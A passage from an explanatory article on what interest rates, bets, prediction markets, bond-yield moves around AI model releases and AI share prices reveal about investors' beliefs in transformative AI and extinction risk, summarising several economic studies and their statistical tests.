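| 50 percent | $81,400 | −2.0 percent |
| 90 percent | $16,300 | −16.6 percent |

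A borrower expects to repay less than she borrowed only if she puts the probability of catastrophe above about 39 percent. At 20 percent, she expects to repay less than she owes but still more than she borrowed, so the loan makes sense only if she has a good use for the money now.

She would also struggle to get the loan. Few banks lend $100,000 for ten years without collateral or a steady income, and most want regular instalments. If she repaid in ten equal yearly payments of about $12,950, and the risk of catastrophe were the same every year, she could expect to avoid about $14,700 of repayments, compared with $32,600 if everything were due at the end. If she offers her house as collateral, she can spend part of its value while still living in it, but the bank can take it if the world survives and she cannot pay. That could easily happen to a programmer who loses her job to AI. The bet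 also depends on the lender being less worried about catastrophe than she is. A lender who shared her estimate would have to charge about 7.4 percent interest to expect a 5 percent return.

Two public bets have used the same structure without collateral. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will soon end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan calls this mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5 percent, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. In a second bet, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), he paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him $500 on the same date if the world survives. Colburn would then have paid more than 19 percent a year in interest.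 A bank loan at about 5 percent would be far cheaper, so the bet works better as a public statement of belief than as a way to raise money.

A pessimist can make the same trade without a lender by saving less. Someone who takes $100,000 out of ten-year TIPS yielding 2.9 percent and spends it gives up about $133,100 if the world survives. That is less than the $162,900 due on the loan, so a pessimist with savings should spend them before borrowing. The trade can't be larger than the savings, however.

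Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took such a view seriously obviously would. The usual reply is that even people who fear doom have good reason to plan for surviving, because heavy borrowing would leave them poorer for decades if everyone lives and would gain them only what they enjoyed beforehand if everyone dies.

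A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose someone has $1 million to spend over twenty years, at zero interest, and sees a 20 percent chance that the world ends after ten. Spending the money evenly would mean $50,000 a year. With a risk aversion of 1, the best plan is about $55,600 a year in the first decade and $44,400 in the second. Switching to that plan is worth as much as a 0.6 percent rise in spending, or roughly $300 a year, and interest on a loan would soon use that up. If the chance is 90 percent, the best plan is $90,900 a year followed by $9,100, and switching is worth as much as a 47 percent rise. Caplan's test is therefore a fair one for people who are nearly certain of an early end, but a poor way to judge the sincerity of someone who puts the chance at 20 percent.

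### What fund managers are paid to find out

Most of the money in bond markets is managed on behalf of clients. Chow and colleagues argue that if real interest rates are wrong, every asset price is wrong and there is a lot of money to be made. A commenter who admitted to knowing little about the subject replied that nobody has a reason to pursue this profit. The commenter argued that clients pay fund managers to choose shares that rise, not to work out whether the world has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending so that the clients can decide whether to spend their savings. Interest rates therefore need not reflect that probability, on this view.

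If investors raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from 1 to 10 percent, a ten-year bond should lose about 9 percent of its value. A fund manager who expected this could profit by betting against bonds, but only if other investors changed their minds soon. Nobody could collect after extinction itself. A manager who waits five years for other investors to agree pays fees and interest all that time, and will probably lose clients or a job.

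Other critics of the original post extended this into a general argument about foresight. A trader who foresees a pandemic or a bankruptcy makes money because everyone eventually has to agree that it happened. After extinction, no one would be left to agree, so a trader who foresees it can profit only if most investors come to expect it while there is still time to spend the winnings.

Pension funds have even less freedom, because they must keep providing for pensions due in 2050 even if a catastrophe might kill their members before then. The members could save less, and interest rates would rise if enough of them did. One worried billionaire who spent a whole fortune would have little effect on the world's savings. On this view, long-term rates reflect the views of millions of savers, weighted by wealth, more than the forecasts of a few well-informed traders.

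The other side of the dispute asks why, if interest rates are too low, believers do not exploit them. They could borrow cheaply for the long term, and those who expected alarm to spread could bet on rising yields. One reason is that individuals cannot borrow as cheaply as governments. The woman who puts extinction at 20 percent would face an effective rate of only 0.6 percent if she could borrow at 2.9 percent, but a bank will charge her more. Another reason is that some believers expect to earn more from AI shares. These reasons apply less well to hedge funds, which can borrow cheaply and bet on a large scale. If a hedge fund expected AI to bring a boom rather than extinction, it could also expect its clients to survive and reward it, although extra money might mean little to people already very rich.

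Low interest rates are weak evidence that informed traders have examined and rejected a 10 percent chance of extinction. They are better evidence that few traders expect a general panic about extinction in the next few years, since traders who bet early on a panic would profit from it.

Experience does not correct the error either. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post about using betting markets to guide governments, points out that people who overestimate an extinction risk gradually lose money by acting on their belief, while people who underestimate it suffer nothing until it happens. Suppose one investor spends 1 percent of their wealth on protection every year and another spends nothing. After thirty years, the first is about 26 percent poorer than the second. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the world would still have a 74 percent chance of lasting that long, and the investor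 who spent nothing would then seem to have been right and would control more of the market's money.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A buyer of Yes at 10 cents and a buyer of No at 90 cents together put up a dollar, and the winner takes it. If the event is human extinction, only the buyer of No can ever collect, because no one would be alive to collect on Yes.

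Suppose a safe three-year bond yields 4.5 percent, so that a dollar in three years costs about 88 cents today. Even a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent will prefer a No contract due on the same date at 80 cents, because it is cheaper than the bond and extinction would make both worthless. But if the platform pays no interest on money tied up in bets, nobody gains by buying No above 88 cents, so Yes can stay as high as about 12 cents whatever traders believe about the chance of extinction.

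Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists contracts on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. One is about how AI will kill everyone, if it does. A reader warned that such markets are polls in which people with more play money have more votes, because those who bet Yes cannot benefit from being right. Many of the markets also have few traders. Other contracts on the list avoid the first problem because they are about things that living people can check, such as whether there will be an international moratorium on advanced AI by the end of 2033, or whether Yudkowsky will declare himself more than 50 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. These are bets on policy and opinion, which may be poor guides to the danger itself.

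*Bets on an Extreme Future* is one of several proposals for tying bets more closely to the danger. It suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are nearer to the event and may know more. Early traders can then collect before any catastrophe, but a rise in the later price might reflect fashion as easily as knowledge.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) replaces the outcome with another forecast. Each trader moves the market's probability from an old value to a new one, and the market pays according to how well the two values match a reference forecast r:

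payment = r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

A trader who moves the probability from 5 to 10 percent earns about 0.021 units if the reference forecast is 10 percent, and loses about 0.017 if it is 5 percent. Because the payoff depends on that forecast, traders can be paid without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. The design can combine what different people know, but no outcome will ever correct a mistake they all share.

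The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that stays useful until nearly the end. In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, he proposed selling tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine stocked with years of food, alongside tickets to an ordinary resort. Both would be valid only after some event, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. The price of the resort ticket would rise if the event became more likely. The price of the shelter ticket would also rise if people expected a disaster to follow, so comparing the two prices would reveal that fear. *Bets on an Extreme Future* objects that this works only if the shelter helps, the owner has time to reach it, and the people at the door still honour tickets. A hostile AI that could find survivors would make the ticket worthless.

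### Catastrophes with survivors

Most of these difficulties shrink if the catastrophe leaves investors alive. Suppose criminals use AI to shut down a country's payment systems for two weeks, and the country's shares fall by 40 percent. Owners of puts and anyone who sold bank shares short would gain, while option sellers and other investors would take the losses. The winners could spend the money within days or weeks, when many people badly need it. But the winners depend on brokers and clearing houses, which handle payments between traders, and the same attack could shut those down.

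Smaller disasters also recur, so people can learn from them. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* therefore recommends markets in events such as nuclear and biotechnology accidents, where people who are too optimistic or too pessimistic lose money repeatedly. The same reasoning applies to AI-assisted cyberattacks, since an insurer that charges too little for cover will soon lose money on claims. It would never have to pay claims for human extinction, so ignoring that risk would not lose it money.

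Share-index puts measure AI risk imprecisely, because they pay out whether a crash comes from AI, a war or a banking crisis. A trader who wants to bet on an AI disaster alone needs a special contract. Strange Loop Canon describes a hypothetical one that a bank would design for a client with a few million dollars. The client would pay regular premiums until a defined AI disaster triggered a payout. The contract would be expensive, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as an AI disaster and who decides.

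Someone who mainly fears extinction may still want this kind of protection if they expect a smaller disaster to come first. Suppose the woman with the loan thinks that half of her 20 percent chance of extinction involves a market crash several months beforehand. Puts would pay her after that crash, or after one that never led to extinction, but they would pay nothing if extinction came without a crash. The price of puts can therefore reflect fear of a crash, but it cannot show how many buyers expect extinction to follow.

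## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields moved around the release of new AI models, because the level of interest rates has too many causes to reveal much about AI. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. In the theory of Chow and colleagues, news of faster AI progress should raise yields instead, because the prospects of a boom and of extinction both push them up.

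A lower yield means a higher price. If the yield on a bond that pays $100 in twenty years falls from 4.5 to 4.4 percent, its price rises from $41.46 to $42.27. Some accounts of the research get this backwards, including a summary by the business school MIT Sloan, which reported that bond prices fell. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reports the direction correctly and quotes the economists as "very, very surprised" by it.

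### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates, from the debut of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The models all come from the frontier labs Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four using rankings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two AI answers. OpenAI had a model in the top five in every ranking they checked, the other three labs did in 47 to 70 percent of rankings, and DeepSeek and Meta did in less than 5 percent. They preferred model releases to dates such as earnings announcements because a release gives investors more information about the technology than about one company's finances.

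They measured yields over two windows around each release, from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and from 30 days before to 30 after. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so the windows often overlap. For instance, 14 February 2025 was ten trading days after OpenAI released o3-mini and five before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A simple average would count that day's full change in yields for both releases.

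To deal with this, the authors used a regression that splits each day's change among the releases around it:

change in yield on a day = α(j₁) + α(j₂) + … + other news

Each j is the number of trading days since a nearby release, and is negative if the release is still to come. On 14 February the sum includes α(10) for o3-mini and α(−5) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The regression estimates one α for each position in the window, using all the releases at once. Adding up the α's from −15 to 15 gives the total change around a typical release. This works if every release has the same effect at the same j and if overlapping effects add up. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

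Yields moved normally until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then began to fall. Early access for outside testers, such as METR's week with GPT-4.5, seems too short to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release, where the odds began to rise only four days beforehand. Traders may have been reacting to information about how good the model would be, which had been coming out gradually for months. Something unrelated to AI may also have been lowering yields.

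### Could the fall be luck?

Thirty dates is a small sample, and inflation reports and central banks also move the bond market every week. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used two tests of how easily the same result could arise by chance.

In the permutation test, a computer runs the regression 5,000 more times, each time replacing the release dates with random trading days while keeping the number in each year the same. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that labs might equally well have released their models on any other trading days of the same year, which is doubtful if one lab's release prompts another to hurry.

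The time-shift test avoids this assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If releases affect yields, the true alignment should produce a larger change than most of the false ones. The test allows for labs reacting to each other, but it assumes that yields fluctuate in much the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

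Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. The researchers tested a dozen combinations of bond type and maturity, which gave them a fair chance of finding a large change by luck. To correct the p-values for this, they compared the largest change across all the bonds with the largest change from the random or shifted dates. With the 15-day window, the corrected p-value is 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, the values are 0.132 and 0.150.

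A p-value of 0.150 means that a change at least this large would occur about 15 percent of the time even if bond traders ignored AI. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and sometimes accept one below 0.10, so this result could be due to chance. It does not show that releases have no effect, and the extra noise in the longer window makes a real effect harder to detect.

Reporting only the window with the stronger result would overstate the evidence. To correct for this, the paper doubles the smaller of the two p-values, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test. Most of the fall in yields happens in the 15 days before a release, which is a reason to prefer the shorter window, but the researchers learned this from the same data. For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

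### Good news and bad news about AI progress

Averaging over all the releases could hide a stronger pattern, because some impress people and others disappoint them. To separate the two groups, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. One of its questions asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

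Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that brought the forecast nearer. For these, the corrected p-values are 0.007 with the 15-day window and 0.040 with the 30-day window in the permutation test, and 0.030 and 0.120 in the time-shift test. For the 13 disappointing releases, every corrected p-value is above 0.7, so any change in yields could easily be due to chance.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ, especially when the second is smaller. A more direct test compared two rankings of the 30 releases, one by how far the forecast moved and one by how far yields moved. Over the 15-day window, the rankings had a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. This is the best evidence in the study that the yield changes are related to AI. Over the 30-day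 window, however, the correlations were only about 0.2, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

Metaculus forecasters have no money at stake and may be slow to update. The 15-day window spans six weeks in all, which is long enough for other AI news to move both the forecast and bond prices. The results are therefore better evidence that yields fall when AI seems to be advancing quickly than that a particular model caused the fall.

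Changing beliefs about extinction or a world of limitless plenty cannot fully explain the moves in yields, because they would leave the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices unchanged. Ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS. The difference was marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more, and stronger at longer maturities. Investors must also have changed their minds about something else, and the obvious candidate is that they came to expect lower long-run inflation.

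Like government bond yields, yields on the bonds of financially solid companies fell around the 17 good-news releases. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price, however, mostly moved no more than they did around random dates.

### Checks and changes since 2025

Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in several ways. Leaving out any one release made little difference. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the good-news releases, though some combinations made the fall statistically insignificant. The fall remained significant at longer maturities when they added measures of surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news to the regression. It was also significant at long maturities when they drew the random dates from days when bond prices were more likely to move, such as days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.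 Adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek weakened the statistical significance, but the pattern remained.

Leaving out three dates is a weaker check than it seems, because releases cluster. Five of the dates fall between 30 January and 27 February 2025, so a single slump in yields that winter could have influenced the results for all five. Splitting the sample by calendar period is a better check. The estimates for good-news releases show yields falling in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though each period contains only three to nine such releases. The estimates for disappointing releases show yields falling in some periods and rising in others.

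*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, reaches a similar result with a simpler count. It tracked the real interest rate that investors can lock in for a five-year loan starting in five years. That rate had risen by about one percentage point overall since January 2023, but it had fallen by about one point in total on the 43 days when five leading labs released significant models. The average fall on those days was 2.3 basis points, which would be unremarkable on any single day.

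Andrews and Farboodi first released the study in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. *Pricing Transformative AI* concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, become less worried about extinction, or both, and suggested that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic. The version that MIT Sloan summarised used 15 release dates from five labs, including DeepSeek, and limited its main analysis to 2023 and 2024. The 2026 version uses twice as many dates and leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample. It also gives much more attention to explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth.

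### Open-weight models and closed ones

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters secret. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models include Google's Gemma series, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The sample runs from November 2022 to August 2025.

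He used a similar regression with separate effects for closed and open-weight releases, and measured changes relative to the general trend in yields. Treasury yields fell around closed releases and rose around open-weight ones. The table gives the total change in basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

| Maturity | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
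| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 20 years | −17.7 | +12.3 | 30.0 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

At maturities of five years or more, the p-values are 0.01 or lower for the closed releases, between 0.06 and 0.13 for the open-weight ones, and below 0.01 for the difference between the two. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

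The contrast held in most of his checks, including when he left out pairs of releases and when he controlled for other news. The rise around open-weight releases is less certain on its own, because in several checks it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. His margins of error are also slightly too narrow. When he tried the method on random dates, his 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 or 92 percent of the time.

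Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than closed ones and more often come from China. Björkegren split the sample by performance, by distance from the best model of the day and, among open-weight models, by country of origin, but none of these explained the difference in yields. The direction of the Metaculus forecast did not explain it either, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. The conflict may come from mixing open-weight and closed models. Among closed models alone, Björkegren found that yields fell more when the forecast moved nearer, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

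The estimated effects are large enough to warrant caution. Taken literally, they imply that 24 closed releases, at 17.6 basis points each, lowered the 30-year yield by about 4.2 percentage points in less than three years, while 23 open-weight releases raised it by about 2.9 points. Some releases were also so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, and the regression separates their effects only by assuming that each release had the typical effect of its kind.

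### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to convert the fall in yields into beliefs. It assumes that bond prices reflect the expectations of one typical investor, whose consumption rises and falls with the whole country's. They applied the interest-rate formula to forward yields, the rates that investors can lock in today for loans that start later. For a loan that starts in ten years and lasts n years, the formula is roughly

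forward yield = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²nσ² + other causes

As before, ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion and g is expected growth. The term d is the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that nobody cares about asset payments, and σ² measures how unsure investors are about the long-run growth rate. A mistake about that rate compounds every year, so the uncertainty term grows with the length of the loan.

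Comparing forward yields across loan lengths can separate uncertainty from the other two explanations. If releases had mainly made investors less sure about growth, forward yields would have fallen more for longer loans. In TIPS data for loans of one to ten years, they fell by almost the same amount at every length. The fall was 0.098 percentage points per release relative to ordinary dates, and only about 1 percent of the random sets of dates produced a larger one.

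The authors set risk aversion at 2. If lower growth expectations explain the whole change of −0.098 points, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by half that amount, or 0.049 percentage points. If extreme outcomes explain the whole change, the average release lowered their annual probability by 0.098 percentage points. A mixture of the two would also fit.

Over all 30 releases, these small changes would have lowered expected growth by a total of 1.47 percentage points, which is nearly all the growth in an economy that expands by 1.5 percent a year. Alternatively, they would have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 2.93 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising that estimate between releases, it would have had to start at 2.93 percent or higher, which amounts to at least a 59 percent chance over thirty years.

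It seems unlikely that investors concluded after each impressive new model that the future would be poorer or less dramatic. Björkegren's results make the fall in yields somewhat less puzzling, because rises around open-weight releases offset much of it. But under the same economic model, the results oddly imply that open-weight releases raise growth expectations or the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, while closed releases lower them. Some people consider open-weight models especially dangerous because users can remove their safeguards, but it is unclear whether bond traders share that view.

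### Could good news lower yields?

The simple model leaves out differences between people, which might explain the fall. In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who set the price of safe bonds miss out on the gains from AI and may lose wages, so they value a guaranteed payment more and yields fall. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the effect on yields is negative and muted at all maturities, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. That fits a fall of a few basis points better than a total fall of several percentage points. Maresca's 2025 model, in which rates rise, fits the fall less well.

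If this explanation is right, a disappointing release should make wages look safer and raise yields. The 2026 economic model explains why yields fall after good news, but not why they fail to rise after bad news. It could also explain why yields respond differently to open and closed models, if investors expect open-weight models to spread the gains more widely. Björkegren cites research showing that open-weight models can cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed models of similar ability, so more of the benefit may go to their users.

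Saving by the rich is another possibility. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Those owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate. In the long run,

interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to accumulate more. If ρ is 4 percent and θW is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If the owners' wealth doubles, it falls to 1.3 percent. This is a more cheerful explanation than Maresca's, because in Caballero's richer economy workers earn higher wages, even though their share of total income is smaller.

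The timing of the fall in yields fits awkwardly with the July version of Caballero's model. In the January 2026 version, the required return falls as investors grow richer during the boom. In the July version, he argues that the economy reaches the richer state only if investors overvalue AI for a while. The resulting rush to build data centres raises interest rates at first, and they end up lower only after enough capital is in place. Long-term bonds could still gain, because their yields depend partly on the distant future, and he cites the fall in long-term yields as support. But Andrews and Farboodi found that around good-news releases TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, where the July version suggests they should rise.

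The response of yields to bad news is also a problem for this explanation. In the January version, a loss of confidence can start a crash that returns the economy to its poorer state, where the interest rate is higher. A disappointing release should make such a crash more likely and so raise long-term yields. However, the model helps explain how yields move after open-weight releases, because cheaper AI would leave less income with wealthy owners, who save most of it.

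Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether government bonds are as safe as the other explanations assume. The US government repays its debts out of future taxes, and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Good news about AI therefore makes the debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield.

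They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. Around the 17 releases in the 2025 data they used, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days. By the same arithmetic, each release needed to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points, or roughly 0.2 points across all 17. This is far more plausible than a cut of 1.47 points. But the calculation is rough, and the same article elsewhere gives the fall in yields as 101 basis points instead of 70.

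Andrews and Farboodi could check this explanation against the price of insurance on US government debt. Five-year Treasury yields fell around good-news releases, but the cost of five-year insurance against a US default mostly moved no more than around random dates. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the insurance covers only default, while Kung and colleagues expect most of the benefit to come from lower inflation and from investors demanding less compensation for holding long-term bonds. A stronger objection is that company bonds also gained. If only the government had become safer, the gap between company and government yields should have widened around good-news releases, but it did not.

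This explanation comes closest to predicting an asymmetry between good and bad news. The authors calculate that an extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108 percent, while one point less growth lowers it by 87 percent. Greater uncertainty about AI therefore helps bondholders and could soften the effect of a disappointing release. But for a change in growth of about a hundredth of a point, the gains and losses are almost identical, so bad news should raise yields by nearly as much as good news lowers them. Open-weight releases are even harder to explain, because they should also raise growth and tax revenue, yet yields rose around them.

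Borrowing by AI companies should instead raise yields. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how data-centre projects add to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that Treasury yields were higher in June 2026 than at the start of the year, partly because of a wave of bond issues. Companies sell bonds over many months, so their borrowing can raise the general level of yields even though yields fall in the weeks around a new model's release.

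### Why bad news does not raise yields

None of these explanations accounts for what happened around the 13 disappointing releases. Fear of a disaster that people survive, which would also lower yields, doesn't account for it either. Yields may have risen a little around these releases, but the sample may have been too small to detect it. There were only two such releases in 2022–23 and four in 2024, and the estimates changed direction from one period to another.

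Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news, because a release might push back the expected date of one particular kind of AI and still convince investors that AI will eventually be very capable. They checked this with another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 disappointing releases, the forecast probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same, with an average rise of 0.5 percentage points. Around the 17 good-news releases, it rose seven times and fell once, with an average rise of 1.3 points.

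If investors care about the more distant question, the releases in the sample were all good or slightly good news, and yields had no reason to rise after any of them. All the explanations in which good news lowers yields could then still be correct. However, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95 percent, which left little room for it to respond to any of the 16 release dates in 2025.

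## What the prices of AI shares imply

Nvidia's shares showed little unusual movement around the model releases that lowered bond yields, but AI shares have risen enormously over several years. That rise is not clear evidence that investors expect transformative AI, because a share price depends on both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and faster growth raises both.

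### Higher profits, higher discount rates

If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate, the price of its shares is

price = D / (r − g)

The price of a share is D / (r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the return that investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. A rise in g alone raises the price, but faster growth across the whole economy also raises r. For the stock market as a whole, ignoring uncertainty, the interest-rate formula gives r = ρ + γg, so the price is D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g).

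Suppose impatience (ρ) is 4 percent and investors raise their growth forecast from 2 to 5 percent a year. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, share prices fall from 16.7 to 11.1 times dividends. With a risk aversion of 1 they stay at 25 times dividends, and with 0.5 they double from 33 to 67 times. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give this as one of four reasons for calling the exercise futile. They cite the economist John Cochrane, who thinks that in practice higher growth lowers share prices. Their note states the mathematical condition for this backwards, but the point still holds. They also observe that only outcomes in which people survive can support a high share price, and that even then shareholders may not receive the profits. OpenAI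 had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company that built such powerful AI. Finally, the winning company may not be listed. Even if investors had been certain in 2023 that OpenAI would transform the world within a year, no share index would have included the company.

An exchange under the post shows how hard it is to infer an unlisted company's prospects from a listed company's share price. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and its return was rumoured to be capped at $105 billion. A reader, Ben West, multiplied that cap by Microsoft's ratio of market value to revenue, which was about ten, and concluded that the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60 percent, to Microsoft's value. Halperin pointed out that the ratio applies to annual revenue, whereas the $105 billion was a total. Spread over ten years, it would justify a rise of about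 6 percent. Microsoft's shares rose about 1 percent when it announced the deal, which is an ordinary daily movement.

The objection about unlisted companies is weaker now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, but investors still cannot buy shares in companies that have not been founded yet.

Matthew Barnett gave the best reply to Chow and colleagues in October 2023. He accepted nearly all their arguments but thought they applied to shares in general. He argued that investors who expect an AI boom should still prefer chip makers to other companies, whatever happens to the market as a whole, because most chip makers are listed and private rivals would find them hard to displace. He added that Nvidia had risen about 161 percent in less than a year, almost exactly the long-run return Chow and colleagues had cited for a bet on rising interest rates.

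Comparing AI shares with other shares removes much of the ambiguity, but two problems remain. First, AI companies' profits lie further in the future, so a rise in interest rates lowers their share prices more. If the discount rate goes from 5 to 7 percent, a payment due in twenty years loses 31 percent of its value, while one due in five years loses 9 percent. AI shares could therefore lag behind others even if investors had become more hopeful about AI. Second, as another reader of Chow and colleagues noted, nobody knows what Nvidia, then valued at about $400 billion, would have been worth if investors had expected no AI boom.

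### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because they are afraid of AI, an idea Chen (2026) develops in *Hedging the Singularity*. Someone who expects AI to take their job can buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. If they lose the job, the shares make up for some of the lost wages.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", which here means a sudden leap in AI productivity that leaves the typical investor poorer. In the main example, total consumption rises by half, but households' share of it halves, so they consume 25 percent less. The gains go to founders, early investors and the owners of companies that may not exist yet. Households would like to own some of that private capital but cannot buy it, and listed AI shares are the closest substitute. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large in a singularity,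 compared with 1.2 times for other listed companies.

Households value that money highly because it arrives when they are short of it. With a risk aversion of 4, a 25 percent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.16 times as much. The ratio of a share's price to its current dividend is then

price / dividend = A / (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [1 − p + p(1 − ξ) × c^(−γ) × Γ]

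A is what households pay today for next year's dividend, as a fraction of this year's dividend. They pay A² for the dividend after that, and so on, and these fractions add up to A / (1 − A). β is the weight people give to next year compared with this one (0.96), and g is ordinary growth (2 percent). p is the chance of a singularity in a given year, and ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. If people survive, their consumption is c times what it would have been without the singularity (c = 0.75), and the share's dividends grow by a factor of Γ (3.2 or 1.2).

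With no chance of a singularity, A is 0.905 and every share trades at 9.5 times its dividend. A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, with no risk of extinction, raises A to 0.930 for ordinary shares, which then trade at 13.3 times their dividend.

The formula works poorly for AI shares because it assumes that every later singularity would again multiply their dividends by 3.2. That is impossible, since the first singularity already raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15 to 32 percent. The formula gives a ratio of 76, while the paper's exact calculation, which follows the economy through successive singularities, gives 26.5.

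| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares: price / dividend | Other shares: price / dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 percent | 20 percent | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 percent | 20 percent | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the gap between the price-dividend ratios of AI shares and other shares comes from investors paying more for AI shares as insurance against a singularity. If a singularity left households' consumption unchanged, AI shares would trade at about 11.8 times dividends and other shares at 9.7, because AI dividends would grow more. The risk of extinction narrows the gap, because some of the singularities that would have enriched AI shareholders kill them instead, which makes the insurance less valuable. This risk would cancel out if investors were comparing claims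 due on the same date and nothing else changed.

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen also wrote the preface and most of an appendix about the process. In the preface, Chen warns that one proposition is wrong as stated. It describes when households would block AI development that benefits society on balance, and it holds only if there is no extinction risk.

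The prices are sounder. In the 1 percent example, the whole stock market is worth 15.25 times its dividends. Other shares pay 85 percent of those dividends and trade at 13.26 times their dividends, so AI shares, which pay the remaining 15 percent, trade at 26.5 times theirs.

### Insurance or optimism?

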